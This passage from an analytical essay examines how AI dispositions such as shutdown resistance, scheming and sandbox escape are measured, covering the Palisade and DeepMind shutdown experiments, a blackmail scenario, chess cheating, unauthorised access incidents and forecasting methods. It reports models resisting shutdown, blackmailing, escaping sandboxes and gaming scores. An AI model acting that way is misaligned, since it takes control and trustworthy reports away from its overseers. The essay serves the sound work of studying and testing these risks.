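Human time works as a unit of task difficulty because tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models too. No disposition has a unit like this. One could try to borrow one from people, for example by rating each situation by the share of employees who would break the rules in it. A model's level would then be the rating of the situations in which it breaks the rules half the time. But nobody has shown that situations that tempt people more also make models more likely to break the rules, and some human temptations, such as wanting to go home early, might not affect a model.

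The methods would also have to agree where they overlap. Contreras's self-reports and human ratings barely agreed even on models that researchers could test both ways, so researchers could not use either one to support the other's results in a setting where only one was available.

Even without a natural unit, a developer could try to keep a scale consistent from one generation of models to the next. Exam boards have a similar task because each year's pupils answer different questions. They can repeat some old questions, called anchors, in the new exam. *IRT Equating using mirt*, a guide to the calculations, describes several ways to use these anchors. One is to estimate the difficulties separately for each exam and then find how to convert one set of anchor difficulties into the other.

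Suppose last year's models took one test of resistance to shutdown, this year's took another, and the two tests share four items. As before, an item's difficulty is a level of resistance. On each scale, zero is the average resistance of the models that took that test, and all the items have the same discrimination.

| Anchor item | Difficulty on old scale | Difficulty on new scale | Old minus new |
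|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the items haven't changed, adding 1 to a score on the new scale gives the score on the old one. This year's average model scores 0 on the new scale and therefore 1 on the old scale, so it is more resistant to shutdown than last year's average model.

Now suppose that item D became well known, and developers trained this year's models to behave well in that particular scenario. Its difficulty on the new scale is then 4.5 instead of 0.5, and its difference is −3. This one bad anchor lowers the average of the four differences from 1 to 0, so the developer wrongly concludes that resistance hasn't changed.

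The fault is easy to spot here because three items agree and one doesn't. Examiners use the term "displacement" for the difference between an anchor's old and current difficulty, and they commonly stop using an item as an anchor if its displacement is large, according to *How much item drift is too much?*. In *Finding Stability* (2022), researchers at ACT, an American testing organisation, compared five methods of identifying such items. Two of the methods kept errors low while discarding few items.

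These methods depend on most of the anchors keeping the same difficulty. If training raised the difficulty of all four items by 1, every difference would be 0 and all four items would give the same wrong result. This is the undetectable shift in intercepts described earlier. Assessment Systems' *Item parameter drift* gives the example of an exam that always reuses the same 20 items, which become more exposed each time. Developers of language models may deliberately train against the whole kind of behaviour that the anchors test, so the anchors are likely to drift together.

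Keeping the items secret would help, as it would in capability tests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data once had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, and their topics were public. A developer could therefore raise its model's time horizon by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. But an item can change even if no developer has seen it. According to *Equating Tests. Part 2*, the same question can be harder or easier at the start of one exam than at the end of another. A shutdown notice might likewise affect an agent differently in its first minute of work than after a week.

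### From one generation of models to the next

The best reason for hope is that developers release new models every few months, and each is usually only somewhat more capable than the last. If each generation shares a range of tasks with the next, the overlaps could form a chain from systems that people can check thoroughly to systems that they can't. Last year's models can also take this year's test without having learned anything in between, unlike last year's pupils. A regulator could keep a few old models as reference points, much as anyone with a furnace could use the melting point of gold.

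Errors build up along such a chain. Ten links with independent random errors of about 0.1 units each have a combined error of about 0.3 units, but if every link is wrong by 0.1 in the same direction, the total is 1 unit. Developers who train every generation to do better on the current tests could easily produce errors in the same direction. Still, a chain with known errors would be much better than a single leap, and researchers could estimate many of the errors by testing old and new models on tasks that neither generation's developers had seen.

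The strongest reason for doubt is that a disposition may appear only when a system could succeed at acting on it. Suppose an agent values escaping human control at 1 and being caught trying at −9, with doing nothing at 0. If its chance of success is $q$, trying is worth

$$q - 9(1 - q) = 10q - 9$$

so an agent that always picks the better option will never try unless its chance of success is above 90 percent. The table shows five generations with identical preferences but growing ability. The last column applies the earlier formula for noisy choice to the same values.

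| Generation | Chance of success | How often a consistent agent tries | How often a noisy agent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | Never | 0.03 percent |
| 2 | 30 percent | Never | 0.2 percent |
| 3 | 50 percent | Never | 2 percent |
| 4 | 70 percent | Never | 12 percent |
| 5 | 95 percent | Always | 62 percent |

With consistent agents, the first four generations overlap perfectly and all the tests agree, but the results don't help predict the fifth. Gmelin's thermometer would likewise have given sensible readings until shortly before the mercury froze. With noisy agents, the rate climbs early enough to give a warning, and an evaluator who knew each agent's chance of success could extrapolate from it. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models made more consistent choices, which would weaken the warning when it was most needed.

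We don't know whether real models have preferences like these, and the example doesn't make it more likely that they do, but it does suggest a better test. The agent's choice depends on how likely it thinks it is to succeed, so instead of waiting for a more capable model, an evaluator can offer a weak one an opportunity that looks easy, such as an unguarded copy of its own weights and a monitor that seems to be switched off. If early generations decline even when they believe they would get away with it, that is evidence about their preferences and not just their abilities. The method stops working once a model is capable enough to recognise the trap, because it will then estimate its chance of success as near zero and behave well whatever it prefers.

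## Judging a reported finding that a model has a dangerous disposition

Most people will come across a test result as one sentence in the news, such as "the model resists shutdown in 90 percent of runs". Five questions help readers decide what to conclude from it.

1. What had to happen in a run for it to count as resistance, and who or what did the counting?
2. Which situations did the researchers put the model in, and how did they choose them?
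3. What else could have produced the behaviour, and which of those explanations did they rule out?
4. Has anyone found the same thing by a different method?
5. To what new setting does someone want to extend the result?

### The shutdown experiments of 2025

The example is close to a real finding. In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the most comprehensive version of the experiment, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran on 13 models. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

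This is a good operational definition because anyone with the logs can check whether a model answered another problem. But it counts only successful attempts, so the rate partly reflects capability.

All the runs also used one task, in which two instructions conflicted. The researchers had told the models to complete the problems and had given them no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt them. When the prompt told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 percent when the prompt added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, and 2 percent when the prompt said that allowing the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

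Google DeepMind's interpretability team built its own version of the test with a stricter definition of compliance. A model complied only if its next step was to ask for the next problem, so a model that saved its answers first did not comply. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of conditions.

| Conditions | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7 percent |
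| Told that a shutdown notice might come and that it must comply | 84 percent |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over everything, and how to comply | 100 percent |
| Told the same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100 percent |
| No advance warning, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100 percent |

In many of the runs that make up the 93 percent in the first row, Gemini was trying to save its results or submit its answers early, so the headline "Gemini resists shutdown in 93 percent of runs" would have been misleading. The team attributed the behavior to ambiguity about which instruction took priority. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time.

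A thousand compliant runs show, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate of non-compliance under those exact instructions is below about 0.3 percent. The rate under other instructions could be higher. The DeepMind team, too, found that Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than the team's own.

The two groups disagree less than it seems. Palisade's researchers say they never claimed the models had a drive to survive, and they agree that the models resisted largely to finish the task. The last row of the table supports this, because a model that valued staying on for its own sake would have had the same reason to resist after finishing. The DeepMind team accepts that a mild preference for staying on might remain, but thinks this test is too sensitive to wording to detect it. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no advance warning and didn't comply, it produced text questioning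 whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

They still dispute how worrying it is if a model resists shutdown only to finish a task. According to the argument from instrumental convergence, which Thorstad traces to Nick Bostrom and others, continuing to run helps with a wide range of goals, so agents with very different goals are likely to try to stay on. Someone who accepts this argument would expect a model to resist shutdown to finish its maths, and would expect the next task to give it another reason to resist. On this view, the clearer instructions fixed only one case.

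The opposing view is that a goal a user has just given a model differs in an important way from one the model brings to every conversation. If a plain sentence reliably overrides the first kind, developers can put that sentence in every agent's instructions. To test this, researchers could write a single general instruction about accepting human control and try it on many kinds of resistance they had not seen when they wrote it. If the instruction worked on nearly all of them, clearer instructions would be a real solution, but if each new situation needed its own wording, they would fix only the cases they were written for.

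Thorstad adds that no significant harm was at stake in the maths task, and that generalising from a single study of a single task is risky. Thorstad also argues that when the models were given a simple instruction to allow the shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, so the results for the other twelve models could even be evidence against widespread resistance.

A more accurate headline would be "Three AI models usually got round a shutdown notice when nobody had told them that shutting down took priority over finishing their maths". That finding is still useful to a company whose staff write hurried instructions for agents, but it provides much less evidence about how an agent would act if it had clear instructions, or if it could prevent its shutdown only by harming someone.

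Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying how people in their training data protect each other, might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or might be showing "something resembling AI solidarity". These explanations lead to different predictions. For example, a model with a general aversion to harm should also protect people, whereas solidarity among AI systems might put people at risk.

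### What scheming research could learn from a chimpanzee

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers thought they had taught apes to use language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and this became famous as evidence that she could combine words. But nobody had worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

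*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes. Summerfield and colleagues work at AISI and take the risk of scheming seriously, but they say that much of the evidence is anecdotal, many studies lack control conditions, and researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also say that researchers assume models have beliefs and goals when they describe results with words such as "pretending". They add that not every study has all these faults.

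Some of Summerfield and colleagues' examples concern definitions. In one study, o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74 percent of its chess games against a strong program, which they accept was cheating. But the study also defined hacks to include unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though a bad player makes unexpected moves too.

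When applying a definition takes judgment, readers should also ask how well the judges agreed. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Suppose two judges each label 5 percent of runs as scheming, at random. They will agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or about 90 percent, of the runs. That looks high, but nearly all of the agreement is on runs that neither judge labeled as scheming, and they will rarely label the same run as scheming.

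To show what a control condition could add, Summerfield and colleagues compare shutdown tests with a test about desserts. Researchers could instruct a model to recommend one dessert, also tell it that another is better, and see how often it switches. Suppose it sticks with its original instruction in 30 percent of the dessert runs and 32 percent of the shutdown runs. The shutdown result would then mostly reflect how the model handles conflicting information. If it stuck with the instruction in only 2 percent of the dessert runs, researchers would need to explain why shutdown made a difference. The control would change the explanation and the likely remedy, but even in the first case the operator would still have a problem, because the model would keep running in nearly a third of the runs where someone had tried to stop it.

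Summerfield and colleagues also object to contrived scenarios. In a widely reported test, a model learned that an employee who was about to shut it down was having an affair, and used this to blackmail him. The researchers had closed off other ways for the model to meet its goal and put it under strong pressure. The result shows that the model can behave this way, but gives little indication of how often it would do so in a less contrived situation. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to hurt anyone off stage.

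People who defend such experiments often accept that the results don't show how likely the behaviour is in practice. One team that studied deception under pressure called its result an existence proof and said it did not aim to estimate that likelihood. Existence proofs are still valuable when the behaviour could do great harm, just as crash tests are useful even though most drivers will never hit a concrete wall.

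The value of an existence proof also depends on how hard the researchers had to search for it. One of Palisade's researchers expects people can elicit almost any fairly simple behaviour from a model if they try enough prompts, and says Palisade got its shutdown result on about the second attempt. Papers rarely report the number of attempts, and readers have no other way to find it out. The same researcher thinks researchers don't yet know how to get from an existence proof to understanding why a model does something or when it will do it again.

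Incidents that nobody staged are the best reply to the complaint that test scenarios are contrived. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner testing the models' hacking skill had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of AISI's test.

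No researcher had written these scenarios to tempt a model into misbehaving, so part of the criticism doesn't apply to them. They still don't settle whether the models were scheming. In every case, the models had been told to break into something, and in the first four they also had false information about where they were.

### A review of nineteen studies

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judged 19 studies of eight properties that might help an AI system escape human control. Three of them independently scored each study on construct validity, content validity (whether a test covers all the important parts of a property) and external validity (whether its results hold outside the test). Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and they settled differences by majority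 vote.

They then turned the scores into labels. A single "insufficient" score made a study's evidence "speculative". Mostly cautionary scores made the property "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the study had found evidence against it. Two or more "reasonable" scores made it "highly" plausible or implausible. These labels describe the quality of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean the risk is small.

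Six of the eight properties were labeled weakly plausible, including strategic deception, which had seven studies, and self-preservation, which had only two. No study had high external validity. Uuk and colleagues also estimated how the labels would change if the raters had been stricter or more lenient.

| Property | Strict raters | Actual raters | Lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
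| Agency | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

Goal misgeneralisation, persuasion and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a system is scored) got the same labels as self-preservation. With strict raters, only strategic deception would still be weakly plausible, while lenient raters would reverse the verdict on situational awareness (a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances).

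The labels also depend on the rule for combining scores, which Uuk and colleagues did not vary. The strongest label requires only two "reasonable" scores out of three, so a study can receive it without good evidence that its result holds outside the test, as one study of situational awareness did.

The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Its negative finding on situational awareness looks dated, given how well leading models now recognise tests. It focuses mostly on capabilities, because Uuk and colleagues found too little research on propensities. They chose studies partly for how influential they were, which probably favoured striking positive results, but they still found no strong evidence for any of the properties.

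Better studies may not fully solve this. To get strong evidence that a model would copy itself and escape outside a test, researchers might have to let it try in realistic conditions, which would be irresponsible. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn regulators not to expect the same standard of evidence for this risk as for simpler ones.

### What a rate over constructed scenarios is a rate of

Developers often test agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In one test, researchers deliberately left weaknesses in the sandbox. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos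 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, described this as a lower tendency to escape.

A model's reported escape rate depends on what counts as an escape. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehaved there far less often than earlier models. Counting every time a model reached outside would therefore make the result seem much more alarming than counting only misuse. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96 percent, so the rate also depends on the instructions.

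In symbols, the rate that a test reports is

$$r = \sum_s w_s\, p_s$$

where $p_s$ is how often the model misbehaves in situation $s$, and $w_s$ is the share of that situation in the test. The researchers choose the shares, and they usually choose tempting situations because ordinary ones would produce too few cases to study. So the 3.1 percent is a rate per tempting scenario of the kind that Anthropic wrote. It can't be read as the share of working days, or of customers, on which Mythos 5.2 will misuse a password.

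It is still good evidence that the newer model behaves better in those scenarios, although Mythos 5.2 is also more inclined to suspect a test. But even a large improvement in a test may not carry over to real use, because a more capable model can find more opportunities to misbehave. For example, if the older model finds a usable weakness in one real task in 1,000 and the newer one in one in 100, the newer model has ten times as many opportunities.

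| Model | Weaknesses found per 100,000 tasks | Share it misuses | Misuses per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 100 | 39 percent | 39 |
| Newer | 1,000 | 3.1 percent | 31 |

With these invented figures for weaknesses, the rate in the test falls to less than a twelfth of what it was, but the number of incidents falls by only a fifth.

Counts from real incidents have the opposite problem, because in most of the records the model had no opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests where it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the four it already knew about.

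| What happened | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nine runs with unsanctioned actions | 43 runs of one AISI test | 21 percent |
| Three incidents of unauthorised access | 141,000 transcripts with possible internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| Four incidents of unauthorised access | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

The rows cover different models and somewhat different behaviour, so they can't be compared directly. But nearly all of the gap between the last two rows comes from the choice of transcripts. Someone could alarm or reassure people without saying anything false, by quoting the first row or the last.

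### How these findings reach decisions

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers must assess four systemic risks, including loss of control. The code describes a model's propensities as inclinations or tendencies to show certain behaviours, such as lawlessness and harmful resistance to having its goals changed. This is close to how evaluators use the word, but the code doesn't provide a scale or a standard test. A developer can satisfy the definition with any of the methods described so far, including ones that give conflicting results.

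Existing public tests leave some risks unmeasured. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the categories of the EU's AI Act. Questions about a model's tendency to make things up accounted for 61.6 percent of the relevant coverage, and none of the questions covered evading human oversight or self-replication.

Developers must still reach a verdict before they release a model. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic explained that the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Raising the estimate was a sensible response to surprising evidence, but neither term has a unit, so an outsider can't tell how much the estimate rose or what further evidence would raise it to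 "moderate".

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk had been low as of July. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. It also doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

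The verdict therefore depended mostly on capability, which METR at least has a scale for, and little on the measurements of disposition. An argument based on limited capability gets weaker with each new generation of models. To reach the same verdict about a much more capable model, a reviewer would need strong safeguards or much better evidence about what the model tends to do.

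## Predicting behaviour without attributing goals

Some researchers doubt that attributing goals to AI systems will ever be much use for predicting their behaviour. On this deflationary view, talk of a system's goals is only shorthand for its behaviour, or adds nothing a forecaster needs. If they are right, developers can stop trying to measure goals and measure behaviour directly.

### Goals as summaries of behaviour

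Belrose and Pope (2024) defend such a view in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay for the AI Optimists blog. They reply to the argument that training will probably produce schemers, because a model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to behave well until training is over, while few other goals lead to good behaviour. They point out that this kind of counting gives absurd results elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network on 992 sums with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such sums, and nearly every function that gets the 992 right gets most of the others wrong. Counting would therefore predict that the network fails on new sums, but such networks learn to do sums they have never seen.

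One could defend the argument by claiming that goals come first and behaviour follows from them. On this view, one part of a model holds its goal and a separate part works out how to achieve whatever that goal is. Belrose and Pope call this goal realism. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a model learns many habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, which people may then find it convenient to summarise as a goal.

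Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit objective inside a system can be a poor guide to what the system does. In one example, a language model suggests many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Someone reading the code might say that the system's goal is to avoid lawsuits. But if it could choose from an enormous number of plans, Belrose and Pope expect it to pick one that fools the classifier, such as a plan in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the managers into cancelling all surgery, although that would prevent lawsuits too. The classifier learned from ordinary medical plans, so it would not give blackmail an extremely low estimate.

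This is a good argument against inferring a system's goal from a label. A realist could answer that the system's goal was always a low score from the classifier, which does predict the endless cleaning. But to predict behaviour from that goal, a forecaster would have to know which plans the language model generates and how the classifier scores them, and someone who knew both could predict the choice without attributing a goal.

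For real models, Belrose and Pope would predict behaviour from the training data. If the data show people pursuing a goal, a model that imitates the data well will behave as if it were pursuing a similar one. They accept that this leaves major questions open, including which of several conflicting patterns will prevail in an unfamiliar situation. This is a large gap, because developers most need predictions for unfamiliar situations.

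Critics also object that goals could be reduced to something simpler without being reduced to behaviour. Physicists reduced temperature to the motion of molecules, not to thermometer readings, and a goal might likewise turn out to be some internal mechanism. People's goals seem to work this way. A woman books a train to Leeds because she wants to be at a wedding there, and if the train is cancelled she will look for a coach. We could predict this from her goal but not from her past bookings.

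Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce a "goal slot", a separate component that holds a system's goal, because training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. Critics reply that evolution also selected whole organisms, which still developed distinct organs. Neither argument establishes whether language models contain such a component.

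### Models as role-players

Other deflationary accounts start from how developers train language models, first to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text and only later to be assistants. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot built this way plays characters and has no beliefs or goals of its own.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user tells a chatbot to think of an object, asks some questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, because it had never settled on one. The researchers think that it doesn't settle on a character either, and that it keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. When a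 chatbot threatens a user, it may be continuing a familiar story about a rogue AI rather than revealing a hidden agenda.

The writer known as janus had proposed a similar account in 2022. In a passage quoted in a discussion of *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, janus looks for a word for something that role-plays "minus the implication that someone is behind the mask".

Treating a model as playing a role yields predictions. Suppose a model's training data end before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. When a user asks who the champions are, the model will probably say France, because a knowledgeable person at the time would have said so. We can predict this without asking what the model wants. But Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models that had not yet been trained as assistants, and they acknowledge that the distinction between playing an agent and being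 one matters less once a model can send emails.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to finished assistants. It proposes that the first stage of training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a developer can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of person would give that answer. This would explain why GPT-4o became hostile after training on code with undisclosed flaws, but not after training on examples where the user had asked for the flaws. It would also explain why a model trained to use archaic bird names said that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the nineteenth century might have.

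This account still attributes goals, but to the character. For example, Marks and colleagues start from Claude's preference against answering harmful requests and predict that it will also not want retraining that would make it answer them, which is an ordinary prediction from a goal.

Researchers are unsure whether anything besides the Assistant character has goals. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. At the other, it is like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, a simple mechanism might select which character the model plays. If training rewarded the model for keeping users engaged, this mechanism might switch between characters until one held the user's attention. The system would then act as if it wanted to keep people talking, even if none of its characters did.

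Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a task that the model liked, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. It favoured the task it liked across 50 versions of the message, while the same model before its assistant training was typically close to even. The Assistant's preferences had affected words that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations show which account of the model's behaviour is correct.

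### Errors without a purpose

If a model's failures don't serve any stable goal, knowing its goals won't help anyone predict them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how far this is true. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

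Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The score for a set of questions is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose answers vary but average out to the right one scores 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about risky behaviour. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, but difficulty can't fully explain the result. When the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer answers were considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

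Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned which point to move towards sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

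Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They qualify this because they believe the models' training objectives matched what the developers intended on these tasks, and they worry that bias would come to dominate where the objectives were wrong.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning, and that no result from its experiments could have justified conclusions about future alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit a hypothesis unrelated to the models tested. According to *From drift to hot mess failures*, the Anthropic paper's author has since suggested a narrower label, something like error-consistency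 across samples.

The agent with the shutdown script shows why the label matters. An evaluator could score each run 1 if the agent leaves the script alone and 0 if the agent disables it, with 1 as the target. The researchers scored programming tasks in a similar way, where each test passes or fails.

| How often the agent disables the script | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
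| 12 percent of runs | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.106 | 0.88 |
| 50 percent of runs | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Every run | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a single yes-or-no outcome, error-incoherence is 1 minus the error rate, so rare misbehaviour always looks incoherent. An agent that tampers in 12% of runs would score 0.88 even if it pursued staying on with great skill in each of those runs. This could happen if the tampering came from a second ranking of outcomes, which Chawla and colleagues' results would allow.

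A model can also be biased, in the sense of making the same mistake consistently, without pursuing a wrong goal. It might, for example, misremember a date every time. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard task, 52 of which were marked wrong. About 30 percent of those 52 were right answers in a different form, such as "and" for "&", which leaves roughly 36 in which the model repeatedly made a real mistake.

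The measure is still useful for forecasting. If a model's errors mostly vary randomly between runs, combining answers from several runs will remove many of them. Hägele and colleagues found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers they averaged. An agent can't use this method to correct an action it can't undo, such as sending an email.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

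A goal-free forecast can be as simple as counting how often a model misbehaves, but counts reveal little about behaviour too rare to show up in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each test query by estimating the probability $p$ that it leads to the behaviour, even if the model's usual answer is harmless. They then look only at the riskiest queries and convert their probabilities into scores:

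$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p), \qquad \psi_n \approx c + d \ln n$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score to expect from the riskiest of $n$ queries. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, this score rises linearly with $\ln n$ once $n$ is large. Jones and colleagues fit $c$ and $d$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.1 percent chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 percent chance. Then $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If the trend follows a straight line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

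| Number of queries | $-\ln p$ for the riskiest | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1 percent |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1 percent |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6 percent |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13 percent |

Behaviour that is unlikely on any one query can also become likely over many. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent.

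Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Using 900 queries, they forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000 to within a factor of ten 86 percent of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, they did so 72 percent of the time. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

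To test forecasts of dispositions, they generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and asked it two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. When no instructions in the small sample had made the bad option the likelier one, which is when a forecast matters most, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. Their forecasts of the share of instructions that would make the model choose the bad option were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve.

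These are good results for a method that assumes nothing about the model's goals. But they come from an old model answering artificial multiple-choice questions. The largest deployment Jones and colleagues simulated was 1,000 times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of queries.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used a more direct method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four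 releases in the GPT-5 series.

The rates of some kinds of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The replays predicted the direction of these changes correctly 84 percent of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts also covers, the replays were right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the usual test. Most forecasts of the rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

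But a forecast of no change was hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replays were closer than that forecast on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and were no better on average. They did better on the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where they were closer on 8.

Williams and colleagues' least accurate prediction was for what they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, their largest error on any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

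Replays also reduce the problem of evaluation awareness. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test, it classified at least 98.9 percent of those from ordinary tests as tests, compared with about 5 percent of real conversations. The rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues gave another model the original transcript, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool calls, and had it imitate the tools' responses. When a model compared real and simulated runs by OpenAI staff, it picked the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing.

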